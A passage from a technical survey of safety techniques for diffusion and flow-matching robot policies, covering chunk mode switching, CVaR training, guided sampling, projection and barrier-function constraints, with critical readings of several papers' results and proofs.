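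They computed this score after each run ended, so the score does not show that the measure could have stopped a robot in time. A robot that has already dropped an object may produce many uncertain predictions afterwards, which would raise the score without giving warning of the drop.

### Switching modes between chunks

Drawing new noise for each chunk can also make the policy switch modes within a single run. If one chunk starts to go left around an obstacle and the next goes right, the executed motion follows neither route, even if each chunk would have been safe on its own.

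Suppose a policy goes left or right with equal probability and the observation hardly changes between predictions. Five independently sampled action chunks then all go to the same side only one time in 16. In practice, moving left usually makes the left route more likely in the next prediction, so the robot often settles on one side. The danger of switching sides is greatest when the robot executes only a few actions at a time or starts exactly between the routes.

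*SEAM* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how abruptly π0.5 changed its commands on LIBERO's long tasks. The policy predicted actions in chunks of 50 and executed ten from each chunk before predicting the next. Jerk, measured as the change between successive changes in the command, was 0.195 where chunks met and 0.094 elsewhere. Mode switching can cause such jumps, but so can a new chunk that continues the same route from a slightly different position.

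Zhan and colleagues compared three ways to make successive chunks agree:

| Method | Success | Jerk where chunks meet | Sampling time per chunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent chunks | 94.8% | 0.195 | 1.00 |
| Averaging overlapping chunks | 82.7% | 0.031 | 1.00 |
| Real-time chunking | 95.1% | 0.090 | 1.22 |
| SEAM | 95.7% | 0.141 | 1.01 |

Averaging gave the smoothest motion but the lowest success rate, so smooth motion does not prove that a route is valid. Averaging can blend incompatible routes, and in one task it also smoothed away the precise timing needed for a grasp.

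Real-time chunking, the method of Black and colleagues, generates the next chunk while the robot is still executing the old one. It keeps the actions the robot will execute during the computation close to their old values and fills in the rest to match. The old chunk's influence weakens for later actions and disappears where that chunk ends.

SEAM uses a simpler correction. After each integration step, it moves the first 20 actions of the new chunk towards the unused part of the old one. The correction starts weak and grows as the noise disappears, closing 20% of the remaining gap in the last step. Liu and colleagues instead train the policy to continue its previous chunk, but this means an existing policy has to be retrained.

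Staying consistent with an earlier plan can also prolong a mistake. In one task, Zhan and colleagues saw real-time chunking continue a grasp that had already failed. Doubling the strength of SEAM's correction reduced its success rate from 95.7% to 89.5%. A robot that follows its old plan too closely may also respond too slowly when someone steps into its path.

### A fast controller that could not run safely

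The clearest evidence that mode switching can be physically hazardous comes from a robot arm controlled 250 times a second. Marquez Julbe, Nubert and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-Based Approximate MPC*, trained a diffusion policy to imitate model predictive control (MPC), which repeatedly solves an optimisation problem to plan the next movements. The arm has seven joints and can often reach the same hand position in several ways, so MPC's solutions form several modes.

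They added two remedies. The first is guidance, which pulls each denoising step towards the previous command sequence so that the policy stays in the same mode. The second stops adding fresh noise in the later denoising steps, after the policy has had a chance to choose a mode. In simulation, these had very different effects on switching and jerk:

| Controller | Success | Mode swaps | Median jerk (rad/s³) |
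|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, neither remedy | 96.33% | 3.00% | 1,149 |
| Diffusion, guidance only | 95.71% | 0.08% | 2,404 |
| Diffusion, both remedies | 95.76% | 0.01% | 58 |
| MPC solver | 93.18% | 0.15% | 8 |

The success rates did not reflect the problem. The unguided policy reached its target slightly more often than the others, but Marquez Julbe and colleagues considered it too jerky and unsafe to run on the real arm. The simulation modelled only the arm's motion, not the forces needed to produce it, so abrupt changes in the commands did not prevent success. Guidance alone nearly eliminated mode swaps but doubled the jerk, so staying on one route was not enough for smooth control.

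With both remedies, the policy succeeded in 93% of tests on the real arm. Marquez Julbe and colleagues also tested whether the arm stayed out of a spherical obstacle region with a 20 cm radius. In simulation, the MPC solver kept the arm out of the region, within a 2 mm tolerance, in every run, while the diffusion policy did so in 88.5% of runs. On the real arm, the diffusion policy entered the region by more than 2 cm in 10% of runs, even with both remedies.

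## Tests of risk-aware training and guided sampling

Marquez Julbe and colleagues used guidance to keep a robot arm on one route. Engineers can also use guidance to steer samples away from collisions, or they can change the training so that the policy assigns less probability to harmful actions. Both approaches make unsafe actions less likely but, unlike hard constraints, don't forbid them.

### Scoring a policy by its worst cases

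A policy can have a good average score despite rare disasters. Suppose the gripper earns 10 points for passing the obstacle and loses 90 for hitting it. The perfect imitator, which hits it in 1% of draws, averages 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 90 = 9 points. A slower policy that never hits the obstacle but earns 8 points each time has a lower average.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average outcome in the worst fraction α of cases:

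CVaR<sub>α</sub>(*X*) = (1/α) ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>α</sup> *F*⁻¹(τ) dτ

Here *F*⁻¹(τ) is the score that separates the worst fraction τ of cases from the rest. At α = 10%, the imitator's worst cases are the 1% of draws that hit the obstacle and 9% that pass it. Its CVaR is (0.01 × (−90) + 0.09 × 10) / 0.1 = 0. The slower policy's CVaR is 8, so it now ranks higher.

α determines how much a rare disaster lowers the CVaR. If the imitator hit the obstacle only once in 10,000 draws, its 10% CVaR would be 9.9, and it would again rank above the slower policy. At α = 0.01%, its CVaR would be −90, but estimating this directly would take far more than 10,000 draws.

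### Training on the worst cases

In *RAMAC*, Fukazawa, Mundada and Soltani (2026) trained generative policies with CVaR. Their method trains two networks, a critic and the policy, using offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recorded actions and rewards without further trials.

The critic predicts the distribution of returns, where a return is the sum of future rewards, discounted so that later rewards count for less. For a state *s*, an action *a* and a fraction τ, it outputs *Z*(*s*, *a*; τ), the return that separates the worst fraction τ of outcomes from the rest. Training moves this output towards *r* + γ*Z*(*s*′, *a*′; τ′), the recorded reward plus the discounted prediction for the next state *s*′ and an action *a*′ drawn from the current policy.

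The policy minimises a combined loss:

*L* = *L*<sub>imitation</sub> − η × E[CVaR<sub>α</sub>(*Z*(*s*, *a*))]

The first term is the usual denoising loss on recorded actions. For the second, the procedure draws an action from the policy, picks several values of τ between 0 and α, and averages the critic's outputs. The gradient of that average passes back through every denoising step. The weight η sets the balance between imitating the data and avoiding bad outcomes.

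The imitation term matters because the critic can badly overrate actions missing from the data. Fukazawa and colleagues also prove that CVaR is sensitive to small changes in the policy. If scores span a range *R* and a change moves a share *q* of the probability, the CVaR over the policy's draws changes by at most *Rq*/α. In the gripper example, *R* is 100 and α is 0.1, so moving 1% of the draws can change the CVaR by up to 10 points. Moving the 1% of draws that hit the obstacle to a safe route raises the CVaR by the full 10 points, from 0 to 10.

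However, the training loss computes a CVaR for each sampled action and then averages over the actions, instead of taking one CVaR over all draws. At +3 cm the gripper hits the obstacle every time, so the CVaR for that action is −90, and the average over all draws is 9, the same as the ordinary mean. The loss therefore penalises risk in what follows an action, including the policy's later draws, but not risk in the current draw. The imitation term also pulls the policy towards the demonstrations that clipped the obstacle.

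The toy test of RAMAC has a single state and two-dimensional actions. Actions near the centre earn a moderate reward without risk, while actions on a ring around it earn more on average but sometimes bring a large penalty. One generative policy trained on average reward drifted to the ring, and another kept both groups of actions. RADAC, the diffusion version of RAMAC, concentrated its actions near the safe centre and did not fill the gap between the centre and the ring. The penalties in this test occur at random after the policy has chosen an action, and the loss measures this kind of risk well.

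The larger test, Stochastic-D4RL, uses simulated running robots that occasionally receive a heavy penalty for going too fast or leaning too far. The table compares RADAC with FQL, often the strongest of the methods trained on average reward.

| Dataset | FQL, mean return | FQL, worst tenth | RADAC, mean return | RADAC, worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 844 | 754 | 917 | 805 |
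| Walker2d, medium-expert | 1,309 | 468 | 1,709 | 573 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 341 | −9 | 1,278 | 801 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 434 | 225 | 526 | 279 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 411 | 5 | 616 | 145 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 373 | −62 | 386 | −8 |

RADAC scored best of the seven methods on every dataset, both on average and in the worst tenth of runs. Some of the gain in the worst tenth may reflect better average performance. On the first Walker2d dataset, the gap between the mean and the worst tenth was wider for RADAC (1,135 points) than for FQL (841). Each worst-tenth figure also comes from only five of 50 runs, too few to reveal very rare disasters.

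On the medium-expert datasets, only about 1% of RADAC's actions were unusually far from the recorded actions in similar states, compared with 6% to 29% for ORAAC, an earlier risk-averse method. ORAAC samples an imitated action and adds a learned correction of limited size, which can move the action off a valid mode. For example, a 7 cm correction would move the gripper from −10 cm to −3 cm, inside the obstacle.

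### Adding safety after training

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, start from a finished diffusion policy and need neither its demonstrations nor a task reward. They need safety costs, which are formulas that give a higher number for a more dangerous action and have a usable gradient. The aim is to stay as close as possible to the original policy μ while keeping the expected value of each cost below a limit. With one cost *c* and a fixed weight λ, the best policy is

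π(*a* | *s*) ∝ μ(*a* | *s*) × exp(−λ*c*(*s*, *a*))

If the cost is 1 for hitting the obstacle and 0 for passing it, setting λ = 3 reduces the perfect imitator's collision risk from 1% to about 0.05%. Reducing it to one in a million requires a λ of about 9.2, and no finite λ reduces it to zero.

PACT trains a network to approximate this policy:

1. Run the current policy and record the states and actions.
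2. Add noise to the recorded actions and let the current network predict how to remove it.
3. When little noise remains, shift that prediction towards lower safety cost.
4. Train a new network to match the shifted prediction.
5. Repeat the procedure, adding a little more of the full weight λ each time.

Applying the full weight at once made the policy drift into unfamiliar states and forget the task. Setting λ too high had a similar effect, while setting it too low made improvement slow and limited. The cost formulas need the exact positions of objects, which a simulator can supply during training, but the finished policy runs without them.

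Wu and colleagues tested four policies on seven simulated tasks for two-armed robots. The safe rate is the share of runs that met every physical safety requirement.

| Policy | Success, before | Success, after | Safe rate, before | Safe rate, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | 45% | 73% | 41% | 65% |
| 3D Diffusion Policy | 27% | 43% | 32% | 41% |
| RDT-1B | 56% | 79% | 36% | 62% |
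| π0.5 | 56% | 81% | 37% | 62% |

Safety and success improved together, probably because many unsafe movements, such as poking a bottle instead of grasping it, also cause the task to fail. But between 35% and 59% of runs still broke a safety requirement after training. When π0.5 stacked blocks, it succeeded in 92% of runs but met the safety requirements in only 30%, so at least 62% of runs were both successful and unsafe.

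Wu and colleagues report a 36.0% improvement in the safe rate across four real-robot tasks, including handing over an egg and fitting a heat sink to a graphics card. Their cost functions cover geometry and motion but not contact forces. They also prove that the expected cost never rises from one round to the next if each round finds the exact solution. They say the method reduces risk but gives no formal guarantee.

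### Guiding each sampling step

Guidance leaves the network unchanged and adds a safety push while it generates an action. Deng, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *SafeBimanual*, use this update for a diffusion policy:

*A*<sup>k−1</sup> = μ(*A*<sup>k</sup>, *o*, *k*) − ρ<sub>k</sub>∇*C*(*Â*) + σ<sub>k</sub>ε

- *A*<sup>k</sup> is the noisy action chunk with *k* denoising steps left, and *o* is the observation.
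- μ(*A*<sup>k</sup>, *o*, *k*) is the average result of an ordinary denoising step.
- *Â* is the network's current estimate of the finished chunk. The cost *C* uses this estimate because costs computed directly on noisy actions are not informative.
- ∇*C* is the gradient of the cost with respect to the noisy chunk. It points towards higher cost, so the minus sign moves the chunk towards lower cost.
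- ρ<sub>k</sub> sets the strength of the push.
- σ<sub>k</sub>ε is the fresh noise that the sampler would add anyway.

Suppose the cost is zero when the gripper is at least 6 cm from the obstacle's centre and rises by 1 for each centimetre closer. Guidance then pushes a sample at +3 cm to the right. If denoising does not pull it back, three steps with ρ = 1 cm move it to +6 cm, and the gripper clears the obstacle. With ρ = 0.2 cm, three steps move it only to +3.6 cm, and the gripper hits the obstacle. With ρ = 10 cm, the first step moves it to +13 cm, further out than any demonstrator went.

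Deng and colleagues examined 1,320 demonstrations and found that five patterns covered 96.2% of the unsafe interactions between two arms: colliding objects, misaligned objects, a gripper poking an object, two grippers tearing an object, and colliding grippers. They wrote a cost function for each pattern. The tearing cost, for example, is the squared change in distance between two grippers holding the same rigid object. A vision-language model selects which costs apply at each stage of a task, and these costs guide sampling only in the last few denoising steps.

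In tests with three policies on eight simulated tasks, guidance raised the success rate by an average of 13.8 percentage points and reduced the share of runs with an unsafe interaction by 18.9 points. The two results overlap, because a run counted as successful only if nothing unsafe happened. About a quarter of the guided runs still contained an unsafe interaction. On a real humanoid robot, unsafe interactions fell by 30.0% over four tasks.

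The choice of costs had a large effect. The diffusion policy had unsafe interactions in 19.8% of runs with the full method, but in 42.5% when all five costs were applied at equal weight throughout, close to the 45.6% for the same policy without guidance in the main test. Deng and colleagues attribute the higher rate to conflicts between the costs. For example, the collision costs always reward moving the two arms or their objects further apart, even when the task requires them to meet.

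### Too weak or too strong

Guidance often has to move a sample towards actions that are rare in the demonstrations, while each denoising step pulls it back towards common ones. *CAPE* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this conflict with a robot planning a path among obstacles, showing three sample paths at each of three guidance strengths. At a strength of 0.2, the paths stayed close to the obstacles and collided. At 0.5, the guidance pulled neighbouring points on a path in opposite directions around the central obstacle, which broke up the path without preventing collisions. At 1.0, the paths bent too sharply for the robot to follow.

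CAPE gets around this by applying weak guidance repeatedly:

1. Generate a complete path from random noise with weak guidance.
2. Execute the first two points.
3. Add a little noise to the rest of the path, at level 2 of 25.
4. Denoise it again, with guidance based on the latest view of the obstacles.
5. Return to step 2.

Each round starts from the path that the previous round improved, so the effects of weak guidance accumulate. Yang, Zhao and colleagues call this mode expansion because the planner reaches routes that one weakly guided sample would miss. The new routes are probably close to the old ones, since the method adds little noise. When the researchers increased the noise to level 10, success in one test fell from 76% to 53%, the same rate as starting from pure noise every time.

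The planner was trained on 1,000 paths without obstacles, then tested in cluttered scenes. The table gives results for a scene of medium difficulty that the robot could see only through its wrist camera. All four methods used the same guidance strength.

| Method | Success | Collision | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy with guidance | 0% | 21% | 79% |
| One guided plan | 36% | 64% | 0% |
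| Repeated guided plans from pure noise | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| CAPE | 76% | 24% | 0% |

The guided diffusion policy had the fewest collisions, but only because it got stuck before reaching the goal, so it would rank as the safest method if judged by collision rate alone. CAPE did best overall, but it still collided in nearly a quarter of runs, and its guidance protects only the end of the arm. On a real robot, CAPE picked up a roll of tape among obstacles in four of five trials, while repeatedly planning from pure noise succeeded in one of five. With so few trials, the difference could easily be due to chance.

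### Manifold rupture

In *Graph-Guided Safe Diffuser*, Yang, Lee and Han (2026) analyse strong guidance mathematically. They treat a whole trajectory as one point in a high-dimensional space. The demonstrated trajectories lie near a smooth surface in that space, called the data manifold, and most points away from it describe motions the robot cannot perform. They use the term "manifold rupture" for when guidance pushes a sample off this surface.

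Their theorem concerns one denoising step of a sample at distance *d* from the surface. Let *F* be the part of the safety push that points directly away from the surface, and *C* the largest possible pull from the learned denoiser. A third number, *R*, limits the combined effect of the surface's curvature and the sampling noise. If

*d*(*F* − *C*) − *R*/2 > 0

then, for small enough steps, the expected squared distance from the surface increases. The proof expands the squared distance around the current sample. The safety push increases it in proportion to *dF*, the denoiser can reduce it by at most *dC*, and *R*/2 covers the worst case for the rest.

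The condition is equivalent to *F* > *C* + *R*/(2*d*). With *C* = 2 and *R* = 1, it requires a push stronger than 3 at a distance of 0.5 and stronger than 12 at a distance of 0.05. The theorem therefore mainly describes samples that have already left the surface. It also covers only one step, so later steps may still bring the sample back.

Yang, Lee and Han measured the safety push and the denoiser's pull in 100 runs of a simulated maze. The push exceeded the pull at least once in every run, and the median ratio of push to pull was 78.7 while the constraint was active. They compared the full push rather than only the part that points away from the surface, so the measurement makes rupture plausible but doesn't confirm the theorem's condition.

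The maze had walls and one circular region that the robot had to avoid. SafeDiffuser, one of the methods in the table, enforces a safety constraint during sampling. The last column gives the smallest distance between the planned path and the circular region, with negative values for paths that enter it.

| Method | Success | Hit a wall | Entered the region | Planned margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
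| No guidance | 52% | 26% | 21% | −0.924 |
| Gradient guidance | 52% | 26% | 21% | −0.922 |
| SafeDiffuser | 36% | 40% | 23% | 0.010 |
| Graph-guided planner | 98% | 2% | 0% | 0.770 |

Gradient guidance was too weak to make a visible difference. SafeDiffuser's plans stayed just outside the forbidden region, but the robot entered it slightly more often and hit the walls much more often than without guidance, which a check of the plans alone would have missed.

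### Choosing a safe route before sampling

The graph-guided planner avoids the conflict by handling safety before diffusion starts. It groups the demonstrated states into nodes and links two nodes if a demonstration moved from one to the other. It then deletes the nodes in unsafe places and finds the route through the rest with the lowest total weight, where short and frequently demonstrated links have lower weights. Diffusion only fills in the motion between neighbouring nodes, without safety guidance.

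Yang, Lee and Han derive a bound on the chance that the motion strays too far from this route. If the route has *M* segments, a safety margin δ and a total random variation *V*, the chance is at most

2*M* × exp(−2*M*δ²/*V*)

With δ = 0.5 and *V* = 1, the bound is 13% for 10 segments and 0.2% for 20. It assumes that deviations within each segment behave like a Brownian bridge, a random path with fixed ends on which large deviations are extremely rare. The supporting measurements cover only the typical spread of the samples and the correlation between segments, so they provide little evidence about large deviations. A policy that occasionally samples a very different motion would break the assumption. Zero entries in 100 runs are also consistent with a risk of up to about 3% per run.

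The method suits navigation and walking better than manipulation, where the same arm position may require different movements depending on what the gripper holds. It also follows a single route, so it loses some of the variety a generative policy can provide. Yang, Lee and Han suggest adding a safety filter when the robot executes the plan.

### Denoising after each push

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Denoising as Projection*, keep the gradient push but change when it happens. Let *D*(*x*) be the denoiser's estimate of the clean trajectory, *f* the cost, and *w* the share of the old sample that a step keeps. Standard guidance denoises first and then pushes:

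*x*<sub>new</sub> = *wx* + (1 − *w*)*D*(*x*) − η∇*f*(*x*)

The corrected version pushes first and then denoises:

*x*<sub>new</sub> = *wx* + (1 − *w*)*D*(*x* − η∇*f*(*x*))

The denoiser can then bring the pushed sample back towards trajectories like those in the data. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested this on a simulated wheeled vehicle that had to follow a given path. They compared the tracking cost of the planned path with that of the path the vehicle took when it executed the planned commands.

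| Path | Guidance | Planned cost | Executed cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | Standard | 0.020 | 1.169 |
| Circle | Corrected | 0.060 | 0.222 |
| First random path | Standard | 0.005 | 0.358 |
| First random path | Corrected | 0.017 | 0.074 |
| Second random path | Standard | 0.052 | 3.883 |
| Second random path | Corrected | 0.021 | 0.185 |

With standard guidance, the planned positions followed the path closely, but the planned commands did not take the vehicle to those positions. The corrected version made positions and commands much more consistent with each other. On three running and walking benchmarks, the corrected version raised scores by less than two points. These tests measure tracking and reward, so they provide only indirect evidence about safety.

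The method also has convergence proofs, which assume an exact denoiser and data that cover the feasible actions. One proof requires the set of feasible actions to be convex, meaning that every point between two feasible actions is also feasible. The gripper's two routes violate that condition. Another proof covers curved surfaces but applies only near them.

When the data contain the unsafe action, the denoiser's correction toward the data cancels a weak push toward the safe action. Suppose a gripper sample is in an unsafe cluster at +3 cm, the safe cluster is at +10 cm, and the remaining noise has a standard deviation of 1 cm. A 2 cm push moves the sample to +5 cm, and an ideal denoiser returns it to +3 cm. A 4 cm push moves it to +7 cm, where the safe cluster is closest, so the denoiser moves it to +10 cm.

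For driving, *BridgeGuard* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes the safety push stronger as the noise disappears. It fits a smooth curve to the predicted path and adjusts that curve instead of the path's individual points, so the path keeps its shape. A learned network estimates which positions other vehicles will make unsafe. On Bench2Drive, a simulated driving benchmark, the method raised one planner's success rate from 58.18% to 74.09% and another's from 74.99% to 76.36%. The paper proves that the final path is safe with probability 1, but only for an idealised continuous process in which the push grows without limit. The proof does not cover the learned network or the finite steps of the real planner.

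### Why a lower violation rate does not bound rare violations

The main safety results for PACT, SafeBimanual and CAPE are averages over all kinds of violation, and such an average can fall while the worst kind becomes more common. Suppose a robot scrapes an object in 40% of runs and crushes a hand in one run in 10,000. If guidance then reduced scrapes to 20% of runs but made crushing ten times as likely, perhaps because strong guidance produces strange movements, the overall violation rate would still fall by about half. Deng and colleagues ran each policy 800 times in simulation, and even at the higher crushing rate, 800 runs would have a 45% chance of containing no crushing.

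This can happen because a safety cost acts only on the hazards it describes. In the maze, SafeDiffuser's constraint covered the forbidden region, but most of the extra failures were collisions with walls.

A limit on expected cost, like the one in PACT's objective, could in principle bound rare events. Suppose crushing a hand costs 1,000 and no cost is negative. If the true average cost per run is at most 0.01, then by Markov's inequality the robot crushes a hand in at most one run in 100,000. But engineers would have to know the true average, and they can't learn it from a test in which no hand is crushed. Crushing a hand once in 1,000 runs would add 1 to the true average cost, 100 times the limit, even if no hand was crushed during the test.

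## Tests of projection, barrier functions and safety filters

Guidance and risk-aware training make unsafe draws rarer, so the benefit of both methods depends on probabilities that are hard to measure. A hard constraint applies to every action the policy draws, however unlikely, so if the constraint is correct and the software enforces it, the probability of an unsafe draw doesn't matter. Engineers can enforce constraints on the sampled action, on the sampling process or on the robot's motion.

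### Moving a draw to the nearest safe action

Projection replaces a sampled action *a* with the closest point in the set *C* of actions that satisfy the constraints:

Π<sub>C</sub>(*a*) = argmin<sub>*x* ∈ *C*</sub> ‖*x* − *a*‖²

In the gripper example, *C* contains every position at least 4 cm from the obstacle's centre. Projection leaves draws at −10 and +10 unchanged and moves the unsafe draw at +3 to +4. It would also make squared-error regression safe, by moving its output from −2.07 to −4.

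The repaired action satisfies the constraint with no margin. If the arm's position error has a standard deviation of 0.5 cm, a gripper sent to +4 still hits the obstacle half the time, so projection only cuts the perfect imitator's collision rate from 1% to 0.5%. Requiring a distance of 5 cm instead of 4 reduces the rate to about 0.02%, but a large margin can close a narrow gap that the robot needs.

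A sample at 0 is equally close to two allowed positions, −4 and +4. Projection moves samples at −0.1 and +0.1 to opposite sides, so a tiny change in the noise changes the route. The problem is worse for a path with several waypoints. Suppose two consecutive waypoints level with the obstacle are at −1 and +1. Projecting each one separately gives −4 and +4, both allowed, but a straight move between them goes through the obstacle.

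Checking only the waypoints can also miss a collision on an unprojected path. A robot that moves at 1 metre per second and has a waypoint every tenth of a second travels 10 cm between checks, which is more than the width of the obstacle. *Continuous-Time Motion Planning and Steering with Global Convergence* (Amiri, Didari and colleagues, 2026) shows that no finite number of checks rules out a collision between them, although for smooth motion the possible overlap shrinks with the square of the spacing. The paper's planner, GlobMP, describes the path as a polynomial in time. The squared distance to the centre of a round obstacle, minus the obstacle's squared radius, is then also a polynomial, and the software tests whether it stays non-negative over the whole interval.

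### During sampling or afterwards

Engineers can project only the finished action or project the sample after every denoising step. Projecting once is simple and does not change the sampling process, but the network cannot adapt the rest of the motion to the repair. No demonstrator passed at +4, so the policy may be unable to continue from there.

Projecting at every step lets the network move the projected sample towards a normal route, at least while the sample is still noisy. If the remaining noise has a standard deviation of 3 cm, an ideal denoiser that receives +4 predicts a finished position of about +8.9, close to the normal right-hand route. With 1 cm of noise left, it predicts +3, where the unsafe cluster lies, and the next projection moves the sample back to +4. The denoiser and the projection can then keep reversing each other's changes until sampling ends.

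Repeated projection can also distort the parts of a sample that the constraint does not cover. *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions* (Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti, 2026) illustrates this with a model that generates pictures of bedrooms, where the lower third of each picture had to be dark. Projection at every step produced something like a strip of black tape across the room, while the paper's own method produced dark furniture. This is a single visual comparison, but the same mechanism could plausibly affect robots, producing a path that obeys the constraint but makes no sense as a movement.

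### Barrier functions

A control barrier function is a smooth function *b* of the system's state that is non-negative when the state is safe and negative when it is not. The controller must keep *b* from falling too fast. A common form of the condition is

d*b*/d*t* ≥ −α*b*

with α greater than zero. Far from danger, *b* is large and may fall quickly. At the boundary, *b* is zero and may not fall at all, so a state that starts safe stays safe. Control theorists call this forward invariance.

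Suppose the gripper is to the right of the obstacle, *b* is its distance from the edge, and α is 2 per second. The gripper may move left at up to 12 cm per second at +10 cm and up to 2 cm per second at +5 cm, but it may not move left at +4 cm. At each moment, the controller solves a quadratic program, a small optimisation problem, to find the smallest change that makes the intended command meet the condition.

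Several planners apply the same condition to a sample as it turns from noise into a path. Here *t* measures progress through sampling, before the robot moves. Forward invariance then means that once a waypoint enters the safe set, the remaining sampling steps will not push it out. It does not guarantee that the robot will stay in the safe set when it follows the path.

SafeDiffuser, the method that kept its plans just outside the forbidden region in the maze test described earlier, starts from random noise. The noise usually breaks the constraints, so the method has to bring every waypoint into the safe set before sampling ends. Some waypoints get stuck at an obstacle's edge while their neighbours move on. Every waypoint is then safe, but the path has a gap, and a robot that crosses the gap may hit the obstacle.

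### Correcting a path after predicting it

Yang, Jang and Han (2025), in *SafeFlowMatcher*, try to avoid these gaps by letting the network produce a rough path before any constraint applies:

1. Draw noise and take one large flow-matching step to a complete candidate path.
2. Restart the sampling clock from that path and follow a weakened version of the learned velocity, which fades to zero by the end.
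3. At each of these correction steps, solve a quadratic program for every waypoint to find the smallest change that meets the barrier condition.
4. Relax the condition in the early correction steps if necessary, and enforce it fully from time *t*<sub>w</sub> onwards.

The barrier condition has a form that also works from outside the safe set. Let δ be a small safety margin and *e* = δ − *b* the amount by which a waypoint falls short of it. The condition forces *e* to shrink at a rate of at least ε*e*<sup>ρ</sup>, where ε is positive and ρ is between 0 and 1. It follows that *e*<sup>1−ρ</sup> shrinks at a rate of at least ε(1 − ρ), so the waypoint reaches the safe set no later than

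*t*<sub>w</sub> + *e*<sup>1−ρ</sup> / (ε(1 − ρ))

where *e* is the shortfall at *t*<sub>w</sub>. Sampling ends at time 1, so the engineer has to choose settings that keep this number below 1. If the shortfall is 1, ρ is 0.5 and full enforcement starts halfway through, ε must be at least 4.

The proof covers the waypoints of the finished plan. It assumes that *b* describes the hazard correctly, that sampling runs continuously rather than in finite steps, and that every quadratic program has a solution. The last assumption can fail at the centre of an obstacle. If *b* = *x*² − 16 for the gripper, its slope at 0 is zero, so to first order no push raises it. Close to the centre, a solution exists but requires a very large push.

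Yang, Jang and Han ran 100 trials per method in a simulated maze with two round forbidden regions. They counted a trap whenever two neighbouring waypoints were further apart than a set threshold. The table includes all three versions of SafeDiffuser. The "constraint from the start" method applies one of these versions to a flow-matching model.

| Method | Lowest barrier value | Paths with a trap | Acceleration | Score |
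|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict and correct, no constraint | −0.904 | 0% | 88 | 1.632 |
| SafeDiffuser, robust | 0.010 | 100% | 423 | 1.435 |
| SafeDiffuser, relaxed | 0.010 | 72% | 398 | 1.442 |
| SafeDiffuser, time-varying | −0.003 | 69% | 125 | 1.506 |
| Flow matching, relaxed constraint from the start | 0.010 | 12% | 6,725 | 1.401 |
| SafeFlowMatcher | 0.010 | 0% | 92 | 1.632 |

The robust version of SafeDiffuser kept every waypoint safe, but every path had a gap. It would still have scored perfectly on a test that checked only the barrier values. SafeFlowMatcher met the constraint and scored no lower than the unconstrained planner, and its paths were nearly as smooth.

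SafeFlowMatcher was also about 50 times faster than SafeDiffuser in one comparison, taking 0.023 seconds per path instead of 1.208. The whole difference comes from using only four correction steps. With 256 steps, SafeFlowMatcher took 1.209 seconds. It needs far fewer steps because it starts from a nearly finished path.

In simulated hopping, SafeFlowMatcher scored 0.917 and SafeDiffuser scored 0.435. In block stacking, they scored 0.76 and 0.72, a difference within the variation between runs. None of these tests used a physical robot.

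### Tightening the constraint gradually

Gadginmath and colleagues avoid a sudden correction in a different way. They loosen the constraint until the initial noise satisfies it, then tighten it as the noise disappears. If *h*(*x*) ≥ 0 is the real constraint, the sampler enforces

*h*(*x*<sub>k</sub>) + *r*<sub>k</sub> ≥ 0

where *k* counts the sampling steps that remain and the allowance *r*<sub>k</sub> shrinks to zero. Suppose the gripper's noise draw is at +1 cm and the constraint is to pass on the right, so *h* = *x* − 4. The draw violates it by 3 cm, and the allowance starts at 3. Halfway through sampling, the allowance is 1.5 and the position must be at least +2.5. At the end it must be at least +4.

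Let *H*<sub>k</sub> be the left-hand side of the inequality. At each step, the correction has to ensure that

*H*<sub>k−1</sub> ≥ (1 − *c*)*H*<sub>k</sub>

with *c* between 0 and 1. The proof is a short induction. *H* is non-negative at the start because of the allowance, and each step keeps at least a non-negative fraction of it. At the end the allowance is zero, so *h* itself is non-negative. The safe set can have any shape, including two separate routes, and the result holds for every noise draw rather than on average. This is possible because the sampler generates its own noise and can look at it before choosing the correction. A controller facing real disturbances has no such advantage.

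The software enforces an approximation of this condition. Predicting *H*<sub>k−1</sub> is difficult when *h* is nonlinear, so the quadratic program uses a linear estimate. Gadginmath and colleagues say they have no bound on the violation that could build up from these estimates over many steps.

The curvature of the constraint determines whether the estimate is conservative. For a round obstacle, with *h* equal to the squared distance from the centre minus the squared radius, a straight-line estimate never exceeds the true value. If the allowance shrinks linearly, as in the main experiments, a step that passes the approximate test also passes the exact one. The robot experiment limits how sharply the planned motion changes, and for that constraint the estimate errs by being too high.

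In 100 Push-T episodes with a pretrained diffusion policy, ordinary sampling exceeded the smoothness limit an average of 14 times per episode. The tightening constraint eliminated these violations, while the average reward stayed at 0.92 and the time per sample rose from 47 to 63 milliseconds. This is evidence that a hard limit on commands can be enforced without reducing reward and with a modest increase in sampling time. The constraint applied only to the commands, so the result does not show whether it prevents collisions. Preventing them would also require a model of how the robot and the block respond to those commands.

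A further theorem is meant to bound how much the corrections change the policy, measured by KL divergence (a measure of how far one distribution is from another). The bound is based on the total size of the corrections, with late corrections counting more. The proof assumes that each corrected step is Gaussian with a shifted mean, but the correction depends on the noise draw, so the step need not be Gaussian. In the gripper example, the method can move a noticeable share of draws to exactly +4. If the uncorrected sampler adds Gaussian noise in its last step, it gives that exact position zero probability, so the true divergence is infinite. This does not affect the safety proof, but it removes the formal support for the claim that the method stays close to the original policy.

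### Safe plans, unsafe runs

Amiri and colleagues tested constrained plans by having a simulated point robot follow them through a maze with two forbidden regions. All the diffusion planners sampled from the same trained model. Each made ten plans, and a simple feedback controller followed each plan for up to 800 steps.

The table shows how many plans stayed out of the forbidden regions, and how many runs did so when the controller executed those plans.

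| Method | Safe plans | Safe runs | Average steps in a forbidden region | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 44.6 | 0.3 s |
| Gradient guidance | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 13.0 | 2.7 s |
| Projection during sampling | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 38.5 | 104 s |
| SafeDiffuser, robust | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 59.9 | 146 s |
| SafeDiffuser, relaxed | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 9.8 | 31 s |
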